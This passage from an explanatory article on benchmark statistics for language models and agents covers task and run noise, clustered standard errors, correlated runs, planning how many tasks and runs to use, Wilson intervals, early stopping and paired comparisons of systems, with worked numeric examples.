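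Most benchmarks are meant to measure a wider ability, so task noise matters as well as run noise. Suppose one system gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and each system gives the same answers on every run. There is no run noise, but the number of correct answers would vary by about 5 from one set of 100 questions to the next, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that the second system knows more. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on run noise alone. With 100 tasks and an average of 50%, the Beta distribution gives a standard error of 3.5 points from task noise, however many runs there are.

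The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the two targets benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the broader population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, uses statistical models to split the variance and estimate how difficult each question is.

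Some evaluators treat ten runs of 500 tasks as 5,000 independent results. At 50% success, that gives a standard error of 0.71 points. The correct value is 0.50 for performance on these 500 tasks and 1.66 for the wider ability, so the pooled figure is too large for the first and far too small for the second. Miller warns against this pooling. Mustahsan and colleagues give the pooled formula for confidence intervals, although they split the variance correctly elsewhere in their paper.

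*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a result from repeated tests of code generation in which the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. Five runs per problem would produce exactly these ratios if three quarters of the variance lay between problems.

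Even the correct formula applies only to new tasks of the same kind. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues argue in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that the prompts in a benchmark are generally not a random sample of anything a user cares about, since each use has its own mix of tasks. A firm that mostly maintains old billing software can't assume that a model's score on its own tasks would lie within two standard errors of the model's score on open-source projects. The difference between the two kinds of work introduces a bias whose size the formula does not measure.

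The usual intervals also need a fairly large number of tasks because they rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept these intervals for benchmarks with thousands of examples but not for those with fewer than a few hundred. For example, if a system solves all 30 tasks of a benchmark, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a system with a true success rate of 90% would get a perfect score about 4% of the time.

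### Tasks that belong together

The formula also assumes that the benchmark's makers drew each task independently, but many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get most of the questions about it wrong, so sixteen questions about one passage carry less information than sixteen about different passages.

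Miller's solution is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. It adds up, for each group, how far the scores of its questions lie above or below the average score, and squares the total:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{g} D_g^2$$

Here $D_g$ is the sum of the distances from the average in group $g$, with distances below the average counted as negative. If scores in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, their distances add up and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the distances partly cancel and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error.

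With Anthropic's models, the correction made a large difference on two of three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about the same passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One mathematics problem in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about the same passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

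A standard error three times as large means that DROP's 9,622 questions give only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. More runs don't change this, because a passage that leads the model to wrong answers in one run will probably do so in the next.

Agent benchmarks also contain groups of related tasks. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could rediscover 95 known security flaws in eight software projects. The best model found 65 of them (68.4%) in at least one of four runs, with a 95% interval from 58.5% to 76.9%. That interval treats the flaws as independent. But the median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code and 31% of those in C, so eight other projects with a different mix of languages could give a result well outside that interval. The 1.58-point floor for SWE-bench Verified is probably too low for the same reason,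 since many of its tasks come from the same project, such as Django.

Sometimes the groups are not labelled. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray find them by grouping prompts whose embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning) are close together. On benchmarks that test how well models resist adversarial prompts, this reduced the average error of the performance estimates by 4% to 73%.

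### Runs that share a cause

Dividing the run variance by $K$ is correct only if the runs are independent. Ten runs on the same afternoon share a server, a software version and a level of traffic. If the hosting company is cutting answers short that day, all ten scores will be too low.

Suppose each score is the system's long-term average plus an error that all runs in the batch share and an error of its own. The variance of a single score is $\sigma^2$, and the shared error accounts for a fraction $\rho$ of it. This fraction is also the correlation between any two runs in the batch. Averaging shrinks the individual errors but leaves the shared one untouched:

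$$\text{Var}(\text{average of } K \text{ runs}) = \sigma^2\left[\frac{1-\rho}{K} + \rho\right]$$

If the correlation between runs is 0.2, the average of ten runs has a variance of 0.28$\sigma^2$, compared with 0.1$\sigma^2$ for ten independent runs. That is higher than the variance from averaging four independent runs, and even an unlimited number of correlated runs would only reduce the variance to that of five independent ones.

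The shared error moves all ten scores together, so it doesn't show up in their scatter. If the standard deviation of a single score is 1.5 points, an evaluator who calculates the standard error from the scatter will typically get about 0.42 points, when the true standard error is 0.79.

Spreading the runs over time helps without extra computation. If only runs on the same day share an error, two runs on each of five days reduce the variance of the average to 0.12$\sigma^2$, which is almost as good as ten independent runs. It also lets the evaluator estimate the shared error by checking whether scores from the same day are closer together than scores from different days. The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the true value will depend on the system and who hosts it.

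Some shared causes change from one run to the next, such as a brief network fault that may spoil many tasks in a single run. Run noise can be calculated from the totals or from the individual tasks, and Wang notes that the two results agree only if chance acts on each task separately. If the standard deviation of the totals is clearly larger than the task-level figure, that suggests something affected many tasks at once. Retraining a model with a new random seed can affect many tasks in this way because it changes the whole system.

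### More variation than coin flips would give

If a system solves a task with probability $p$ in every run, independently of the other runs, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) reports that results of repeated evaluations often vary more than they would under this distribution, especially for agents. Statisticians call the excess variation overdispersion.

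The analysis starts with a Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and predicts an agent's chance of success from its ability and the task's difficulty. It then lets the actual chance for each agent and task vary around the prediction, which turns the binomial distribution into a Beta-Binomial one. This fitted the results much better on both the AIME 2025 mathematics problems and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The ranking of the agents hardly changed (the correlation was at least 0.995), but the standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

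Simecek and colleagues reached the same conclusion with the security flaws, where the Beta-Binomial model predicted held-out results far better than the binomial one. This confirmation isn't independent, because Buran and Čadek also co-wrote the paper and the company behind the paper sells tools for finding such flaws.

Runs can be overdispersed even when they are independent. The Rasch model assumes that the same tasks are hard for every agent. Suppose it gives an agent a 60% chance on a geometry problem, but this agent is good at geometry and solves the problem every time. Its runs, though independent, agree more often than a 60% chance implies. The Beta-Binomial distribution can't distinguish this from a shared cause, because the variance of the average has the same form in both cases, with $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$.

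If the tasks are independent, an evaluator can calculate the standard error from the spread of the task averages, as Miller recommends, without knowing which explanation is right. That spread already includes any correlation between runs of the same task. Methods that instead estimate ability from a model and assume binomial noise around it are riskier.

Repeated verdicts from a model grader can be correlated even more strongly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimated how often graders accept wrong answers and compared the estimates with rates based on human labels in 42 settings. Intervals that treated the repeated verdicts as independent excluded the human-labeled rate in all 42. Intervals that allowed for correlation were about twelve times as wide on VerifyBench and contained the human-labeled rate in 19 of its 21 settings. On a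 harder version of the benchmark, they contained it in only 12 of 21.

### Errors that no number of runs removes

None of these formulas includes bias, so repeating runs can make an evaluator more confident in a wrong score. Suppose a scoring fault takes 3 points off every run in the 500-task example, and the evaluator cares only about those 500 tasks. After one run, the 95% interval extends 3.1 points to either side and contains the correct value about half the time. After ten runs, it extends 1 point and almost never contains the correct value.

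Repetition does not reduce the error caused by wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong for 10 of the 500 tasks, a system that always solves those tasks correctly loses 2 percentage points in every run. Repetition can help find the mistakes, because a task that strong systems fail every time is worth checking by hand.

Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. It occurs when benchmark tasks end up in a model's training data, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out, and it will usually recall the same answer in the next run. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST announced an evaluation programme in July 2026 that addresses this by keeping its test data away from developers.

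Fixed limits on time or memory also shift every run in the same direction, as the 6-point effect in Anthropic's test of resource settings showed. To reflect real use, Mustahsan and colleagues stopped any attempt still running after 120 seconds and counted it as a failure. The resulting score is fair for a product with that limit but too low for anyone willing to wait five minutes, and running each question 64 times does not correct it.

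Prompt wording is a less obvious source of noise. Different wordings give different scores, but an evaluator who uses only one never sees the difference. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) simulated what happens when researchers ignore the choice of prompt and grader. As they add tasks, their confidence intervals miss the true value more often, because the intervals narrow while the error from the prompt and grader stays the same.

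An evaluator can turn this bias into noise by varying the prompt. If each of ten runs uses a different, independently written wording, averaging them reduces the variance due to wording tenfold, just as it does run variance. The average over wordings is more useful than the score for one arbitrary wording, unless users will always send that exact prompt.

The harness is harder to average over because there are few to choose from and some suit a given model badly. Devstral-2 averaged 29 points higher in one harness than in another, over ten runs in each. Run noise gives each average a standard error of less than half a point, so more runs would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

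## Choosing the number of tasks and runs

An evaluator can calculate how many tasks and runs an evaluation needs before paying for them. The calculation starts with the smallest difference that would change a decision. If a company would switch to a new coding agent only for a gain of 2 points or more, it has no reason to pay for an evaluation that can detect half a point. The evaluator then estimates the noise from a small pilot or earlier results, calculates the number of tasks and runs, and commits to that number before the main evaluation.

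### Detecting a difference of 2 points

Suppose two systems each complete $n$ runs of the same benchmark, and both have a run-to-run standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between their average scores has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

At the usual 5% significance level, a difference is significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Comparing two equally good systems will therefore give a false positive 5% of the time. The evaluator also has to choose the statistical power, the probability that the test detects a true difference of a given size, which is conventionally set at 80%.

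If the true difference is $\delta$, the measured difference will be above $\delta - 0.84\,\text{SE}$ in 80% of evaluations. Power reaches 80% when this point coincides with the threshold for significance:

$$\delta - 0.84\,\text{SE} = 1.96\,\text{SE}$$

Substituting the standard error and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

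With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 8.8 runs, so nine per system. Halving the difference quadruples the number, to 36. Bjarnason and colleagues used this formula to calculate the runs needed at the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they had measured on SWE-bench Verified:

| Difference to detect | $\sigma$ = 0.7 points | $\sigma$ = 1.5 points | $\sigma$ = 1.8 points |
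|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs per system | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median standard deviation, comparing one run of each system would detect a true 2-point improvement only about 16% of the time. One run of each would have 80% power only if the true difference were at least about 5.9 points. Stricter requirements raise the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point improvement to 14 per system at the 1% significance level, or 15 at the 5% level with 95% power.

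An evaluator who has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same runs needs about one more run per system than these numbers indicate, because the formula only works if $\sigma$ is already known. The formula also requires scores to be roughly normally distributed. Scores from eleven of the twelve configurations in the KTH experiment passed a normality test, although ten runs would reveal only a large departure from normality.

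### Estimating the noise from a pilot

The required number of runs depends on the square of $\sigma$, so a poor estimate of the noise can make the planned number much too low or too high. Suppose a pilot of ten benchmark runs gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the true value extends from about 1.0 to 2.7 points. Detecting a 2-point difference could therefore take from 5 to 30 runs per system.

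Results on individual tasks give a much better estimate of the run variance from fewer runs. With two runs of a benchmark, the evaluator only needs to count the tasks that the system solved in one run and failed in the other. Half the share of such tasks estimates the run variance. If the results differ on 125 of 500 tasks (25%), the run variance is 0.125, and the run-to-run standard deviation of the score is $\sqrt{0.125/500}$, or 1.58 points. The number of runs needed to detect a 2-point difference is then 10, and the uncertainty of the two-run pilot only widens this to between 9 and 12.

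This shortcut doesn't account for anything that affects many tasks at once, such as a slow server, although a large gap between the two totals would suggest such a problem.

### When the result has to hold for other tasks

The KTH table counts only run noise. Thirty-six runs per system are enough to detect a 1-point difference on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, but the same difference might not appear on another 500 programming tasks. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks that includes task noise:

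$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + \dfrac{v_A}{K} + \dfrac{v_B}{K}\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $K$ is the number of times each system runs each task, and $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the run variances of the two systems. The new quantity is $\omega^2$, the variance across tasks of the difference between the two systems' success rates. If one system were better by the same amount on every task, $\omega^2$ would be zero, and the formula would reduce to the one behind the KTH table.

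Take again a benchmark of 500 tasks on which both systems average about 50%, with a task variance and a run variance of 0.125 each. Suppose the correlation between their success rates across tasks is 0.5, so $\omega^2$ is also 0.125. The smallest difference the evaluation can detect with 80% power is then:

| Runs per task by each system | On these 500 tasks | On tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
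| 1 | 6.3 points | 7.7 points |
| 4 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| 36 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| No limit | 0 | 4.4 |

An evaluator who wants to know whether one system is 2 points better at programming in general would need more tasks. Two versions of the same system usually succeed and fail on similar tasks, which makes $\omega^2$ smaller. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest detectable difference would be 2.0 points instead of 4.4.

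Miller works through an example with no run noise, in which an evaluator wants to detect a difference of 3 points. He calculates that this requires 969 questions and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. However, he mistakenly uses an $\omega^2$ of 1/9. The variances and correlation he assumes give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to 727 questions. The same mistake affects his example of a benchmark with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond. He calculates that collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but with the corrected value it falls from 12.9 to 6.8. Either way, a benchmark of that size can't reliably separate two systems that are 3 points apart.

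### More tasks or more runs

Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,000 attempts by one system and has a large supply of tasks. If $M$ is the total number of attempts, then $N = M/K$, and the squared standard error of the system's score is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{K \times \text{task variance} + \text{run variance}}{M}$$

For a fixed total number of attempts, the standard error grows with $K$, the number of attempts per task, so the best plan is to attempt as many different tasks as possible, once each. If the between-task and within-task variances are both 0.125, one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Two attempts at each of 500 tasks give 1.9 points, and ten attempts at each of 100 tasks give 3.7.

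New tasks add less information when they resemble the old ones. Qiu (2026) measured this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each of its school mathematics templates into many problems. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across random selections of 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only 10 templates. With 10 templates, the usual 95% interval was no wider and contained the correct score only about half the time.

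The standard formula from survey research shows why. If a benchmark has $V$ problems from each source and the correlation between results on problems from the same source is $\rho$, the variance is higher than for unrelated problems by a factor of

$$1 + (V-1)\rho$$

On GSM-Symbolic the correlation was 0.74. Ten problems per template therefore increase the variance 7.7 times, so the 100 problems are worth only about 13 unrelated ones. (The measured increase was even larger, because the comparison set of 100 templates included a large share of all the templates available.)

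Tasks from the same software project are much less alike. The typical correlation between them on SWE-bench Verified was about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks picked at random from the whole benchmark. A team that evaluates on a small subset to save money should still spread it over as many projects as it can.

An evaluator can predict this loss of precision from earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used the published results of three randomly chosen agents to predict how much the standard deviation would grow for other agents when all tasks came from two projects. The typical error was about 1%, but some choices of three agents gave errors of up to 13%. This prediction required no new model calls. On GSM-Symbolic, Qiu had to run a pilot, which took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for a complete evaluation. A pilot that large is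 worthwhile only if the evaluator uses it to plan many evaluations.

### When repeating tasks pays

Repeating runs on the same tasks makes sense when new tasks are expensive or unavailable. CUAD, a benchmark for understanding contracts, has 510 documents that law students labelled and experienced lawyers checked. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate that this work cost about $2 million, or $3,900 per document.

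If writing a task costs $c_{\text{task}}$ and one run of it costs $c_{\text{run}}$, an evaluation with $N$ tasks costs $N(c_{\text{task}} + Kc_{\text{run}})$. A budget $B$ therefore pays for $B/(c_{\text{task}} + Kc_{\text{run}})$ tasks, and the squared standard error is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{B}\left(\text{task variance} + \frac{\text{run variance}}{K}\right)\left(c_{\text{task}} + K c_{\text{run}}\right)$$

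Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on $K$. One is $K$ times the task variance times the cost of a run, which grows as the evaluator adds repeats. The other is the run variance times the cost of a task, divided by $K$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{task}} \times \text{run variance}}{c_{\text{run}} \times \text{task variance}}}$$

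If a task costs $400 to write and $4 to run, and the two variances are equal, the best number of runs per task is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. With both variances at 0.125, a budget of $44,000 gives these results:

| Runs per task | Cost per task, with runs | Tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $404 | 108 | 4.8 points |
| 5 | $420 | 104 | 3.8 |
| 10 | $440 | 100 | 3.7 |
| 20 | $480 | 91 | 3.8 |
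| 100 | $800 | 55 | 4.8 |

Using 5 to 20 runs is almost as good as using 10, so the evaluator needs only rough estimates of the costs and variances. At CUAD's cost per document and $4 a run, the formula would give about 31 runs.

A benchmark's makers write each task once but run it on every system they evaluate. If they plan to test ten systems, each repeat costs $40 instead of $4, and the best number of runs per task falls from 10 to about 3. An evaluator who uses an existing benchmark pays nothing for its tasks and should attempt all of them before repeating any. Any budget left after that can only go toward more runs.

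### Extra runs for uncertain tasks

Repeating every task the same number of times wastes runs on tasks that the system always solves or always fails. For a fixed total number of runs, run noise is lowest when the number of runs on each task is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, the standard deviation of a single result on a task with success rate $p_i$. A task with a 50% success rate then gets about 1.7 times as many runs as a task with a 90% success rate.

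The ideal allocation offers a modest improvement. If success rates follow the U-shaped Beta distribution from the 500-task example, it reduces the variance from run noise by 19%. It does not reduce task noise, so if the score has to generalize to other tasks, the total variance falls by less than 4% at an average of four runs per task.

Unequal numbers of runs also make it easy to calculate the wrong score. Suppose a system always solves 60 of 100 tasks and solves the other 40 half the time, so its average is 80%, and the evaluator runs each easy task twice and each uncertain task ten times. Dividing the successes by the attempts gives 320 out of 520, or about 62%, because the uncertain tasks account for most of the attempts. The evaluator has to calculate a success rate for each task first and then average over the tasks.

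Even that average is biased if the early results decide which tasks get more runs and also count towards the score. Suppose the evaluator runs every task twice and adds eight runs wherever the two results disagree. Consider a task with a true success rate of 80%:

- Both runs succeed 64% of the time, and the evaluator records 100%.
- Both runs fail 4% of the time, and the evaluator records 0%.
- The runs disagree 32% of the time. After eight more runs, the recorded rate averages 74%.

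The expected result is 87.7%, almost 8 points too high. With only the two initial runs, it would have been correct, because the tasks with mixed results would have scored 50% and balanced those that succeeded twice by luck. The extra runs raise the scores of the mixed tasks but leave the lucky ones at 100%. The bias is downwards for tasks with success rates below 50%, so it partly cancels over a benchmark. If a system averages 80% and its success rates follow the corresponding Beta distribution, its score will still be about 1.3 points too high.

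To avoid this, the evaluator can use the pilot only to decide how many runs each task gets and calculate the score from new runs, with at least one for every task. But then the pilot runs don't count toward the score, and there can easily be more of them than the better allocation saves. For most evaluations, it is better to give every task the same number of runs.

### Intervals for small benchmarks

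Many benchmarks with expensive tasks are small. MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning competitions, and one sitting of the AIME mathematics competition has 15 problems. At these sizes, the usual confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score can include impossible values. If a system solves 28 of 30 tasks (93.3%), the standard error is 4.6 points and the interval extends from 84.4% to 102.3%.

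The usual method calculates the standard error as if the observed score were the true one. A system that truly scores 79% varies more than one that scores 93.3%, so a lucky 28 out of 30 is more plausible for it than the usual interval suggests. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, uses the standard error that belongs to each possible true score and keeps all the scores for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors. Solving for the two end points gives

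$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed score, $N$ is the number of tasks and $z = 1.96$. For 28 of 30, the interval runs from 79% to 98%. If the system solves all 30, it runs from 89% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods of calculating 95% intervals on tens of thousands of simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 tasks. With 100 tasks, the usual interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller benchmarks. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results, also produced intervals that contained the true score less than 95% of the time. The Wilson interval came close to 95%, as did a Bayesian method that starts by treating every true score as equally likely and updates on the results. When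 a model solves 28 of 30 tasks, the Bayesian interval is almost identical to Wilson's.

The simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because they drew the true scores from the same even distribution that it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues repeated them with other distributions and found that the Bayesian method generally did at least as well as the usual interval. They don't name a minimum number of tasks for the usual interval, because it depends on the circumstances. They argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and perform no worse on large benchmarks. The difference is small at 100 tasks, so the choice of method matters most for benchmarks with a few dozen tasks or with scores close to 0% or 100%.

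There doesn't seem to be a published rebuttal, and later work mostly agrees. In the simulations of *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the usual 95% interval consistently contained the true value less than 95% of the time. The Wilson interval contained it at a rate mostly within 2.5 points of 95%, with a low of 89% for a sample of 11 and a true score of 95%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also warns against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items, and the software he wrote reports no statistics for fewer than 15. He criticises a Bayesian method for comparing two systems on the same pass-or-fail tasks, apparently the one Bowyer and colleagues propose, because it gets worse beyond about 125 items. That would limit where the method is useful, but it isn't a reason to use the usual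 interval on small benchmarks.

The Wilson interval requires results that are independent and either right or wrong, as Chandrahas (2026) notes in *evalci*, a paper on a free software library that calculates the interval. It therefore suits one run of each task, not pooled attempts from several runs.

### Why stopping at a good result misleads

An evaluator who has planned ten runs per system might check the results after every two and stop as soon as the new system is significantly ahead. Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. When the systems are equally good, each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one in five equally spaced checks is about 14%. It would be 23% if the checks were independent, but they share much of their data. Without a limit on the number of checks, a false alarm is certain to occur eventually.

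Someone who accepts a good first result but reruns a disappointing one tends to publish lucky scores, even if every rerun uses the correct settings.

Medical researchers have long had methods for ending a trial early without increasing the risk of a false alarm. The simplest is to divide the 5% among the planned checks and test each of the five at the 1% level. The O'Brien-Fleming design uses the data more efficiently by requiring very strong evidence at the first check and relaxing the threshold later. For five checks with a known standard deviation of 1.5 points, its thresholds are:

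| Runs per system so far | Standard errors required | Lead required |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.56 | 6.8 points |
| 4 | 3.23 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 2.63 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 2.28 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.04 | 1.4 |

The total risk of a false alarm stays at 5%, and ten runs per system are still enough to detect a 2-point difference with 80% power. If the true difference is 5 points, the evaluation will usually end after four runs, which saves more than half the cost. The evaluator has to fix the number and timing of the checks in advance and needs a good estimate of the standard deviation from a pilot.

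The measured lead tends to be too large when an evaluation ends early. If the true difference is 2 points and the evaluation stops after four runs, the measured lead must be at least 3.4 points, because a smaller lead would not have crossed the threshold. An evaluator who needs an accurate estimate of the difference should complete all ten runs.

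## Comparing two systems or two training checkpoints

When two systems attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can compare their results on each task instead of only their total scores. This paired comparison needs no extra runs. It usually makes a real difference easier to detect, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores with little effect on the gap between them.

Suppose systems A and B each attempt the same ten tasks once:

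| Tasks | A | B | Difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | solved | solved | 0 |
| 5 and 6 | solved | failed | +1 |
| 7 | failed | solved | −1 |
| 8 to 10 | failed | failed | 0 |

A scores 60% and B scores 50%. The variance of the difference on a single task is

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}\,A + \text{Var}\,B - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is positive when the two systems tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Here the variances are 0.24 and 0.25 and the covariance is 0.10, so the variance of the difference is 0.24 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.29. Dividing by ten tasks and taking the square root gives a standard error of 17 points for A's 10-point lead. Someone who knew only the two totals would have to leave out the covariance and would get a standard error of 22 points.

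If both systems have the same variance and their results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller works through such a case and puts the saving at a third, because of the same arithmetic mistake that affects his planning example.)

Pairing reduces only task noise. A lucky attempt by A at a task doesn't make B's attempt any luckier, so the run noise of the two systems adds up in full.

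### Only the tasks with different results count

If each system has one pass-or-fail result per task, the evaluator needs just two numbers: the tasks that only A solved, $W_A$, and the tasks that only B solved, $W_B$. The lead, measured in standard errors, is approximately

$$z = \frac{W_A - W_B}{\sqrt{W_A + W_B}}$$

and it is significant at the 5% level when it is above 1.96 or below −1.96. This is the sign test, which Wang shows to be practically equivalent to calculating the paired variance.

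The coding agent from the beginning, which solved 165 of 500 tasks when its predecessor had solved 155, could have got there in very different ways:

| Both solved | Only the new version | Only the old version | Neither | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15 | 5 | 330 | 2.2 |
| 104 | 61 | 51 | 284 | 0.9 |

In the first case the ten-task lead is significant, though only just (p = 0.04). The second case is close to what two runs of an unchanged agent would produce. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points, two such runs disagree on about 112 of the 500 tasks. Both cases have the same published totals, so a reader needs the results on individual tasks to tell them apart.

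Miller therefore recommends that reports include the difference between each pair of models, its paired standard error and the correlation between their results.

The formula for $z$ is unreliable when the two systems' results differ on only a few tasks. An exact calculation instead treats each of those tasks as a coin flip, and Chandrahas's software library switches to it when there are fewer than 25 of them. When each system has several runs per task, a permutation test can replace the exact calculation. It randomly keeps or flips the sign of each task's average difference, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the overall difference is at least as large as the observed one.

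### What pairing and averaging gain

Wang calculated how large a measured lead has to be before it is significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, for two typical models that score about 50%:

| | One run of each model | Averaged over many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

The threshold falls to 4 points or less only with both methods, because each leaves one kind of noise almost untouched. (To have an 80% chance of detecting a lead, the true difference must be about 1.4 times these thresholds.)

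Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gives unpaired confidence intervals of about ±7 points. By that method, two models' scores must differ by about 10 points for the difference to be statistically significant, and Wang notes that many of the report's comparisons show smaller gaps.

His measurements cover more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, run noise is usually larger than task noise. On MATH500, the standard error from task noise was typically less than half the standard error from run noise. This is probably because language models are trained on similar data with similar methods, so the same questions are hard for them. Repeated runs are therefore more valuable for comparing two systems than for estimating one system's score on new tasks.

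All of this evidence comes from tests with right and wrong answers, and the analysis doesn't adjust for groups of related questions.

### Judging a lead from two bare scores

Most published comparisons give no results for individual tasks. For these, Wang offers a rule of thumb: the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of one model's score,

$$\text{SE}(A-B) \approx \text{SE}(A) = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{N}}$$

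where $p$ is the score and $N$ the number of tasks.

The Beta distribution from the 500-task example shows why this works. Under that distribution, half of a single score's variance comes from the tasks and half from the run. If two models have the same success rate on every task, the task noise cancels in the comparison. The run noise from both models remains, so the difference between their scores has the same variance as one score.

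The rule does not hold for multiple-choice tests on which the models do little better than guessing. On these tests, the noise is closer to the unpaired value, which is about 40% higher.

For the agents at 33% and 31% on 500 tasks, the rule gives a standard error of 2.1 points, so the 2-point lead is just under one standard error. Published leads of about the same size can be much stronger or weaker evidence of a real difference. Llama 3 405B leads a version of GPT-4 by 2.2 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. The standard error there is about 0.3 points, so the lead is more than seven standard errors and chance is not a plausible explanation.

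On a small benchmark, such a lead is almost no evidence. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) compared the reasoning model Light-R1 with R1-Distill, the model it was trained from. Over ten runs each on the 30 problems of AIME'25, Light-R1 averaged 41.0% and R1-Distill 39.0%. For single runs, the rule gives a standard error of 9 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the uncertainty, but the variation between runs alone still gives a standard error of 2.2 points.

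A statistically significant lead can still come from a difference in harness or prompt. The MMLU scores come from one table in Meta's report, but Chandrahas points out that the report doesn't disclose whether Meta reproduced every competitor's score or took some from the developers.

Long leaderboards also involve many comparisons at once. Ranking nine models means comparing 36 pairs, and if all nine models were equally good, about two pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. The Holm correction controls this by testing the smallest p-value against 5% divided by 36, the next against 5% divided by 35, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

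Chandrahas applied it to the nine models in Meta's MMLU table and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant. However, he had to use an unpaired test because the answers to individual questions aren't public, and he says a paired test could only reduce the number of non-significant gaps. By Wang's rule, all three gaps are more than three standard errors, which would be enough to make them significant even after the correction. The result is therefore better evidence that readers lose information when question-level results stay private than that the ranking is full of noise.

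### When a higher average is not a better system

Wang recommends averaging for most controlled experiments, such as comparing two training methods, but warns that the average success rate can be the wrong thing to compare.

Suppose model A answers each question correctly 60% of the time and model B 90% of the time. If users can run a model many times and take the most common answer, both models will almost always be right, and the 30-point gap will nearly disappear.

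The model with the better average can be the less useful one. Suppose model A solves every problem on 10% of attempts, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. B's average is 50% and A's is 10%. But if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, A will solve every problem with enough attempts, while B will never solve more than half. Training that makes a model's answers less varied can produce this trade-off.

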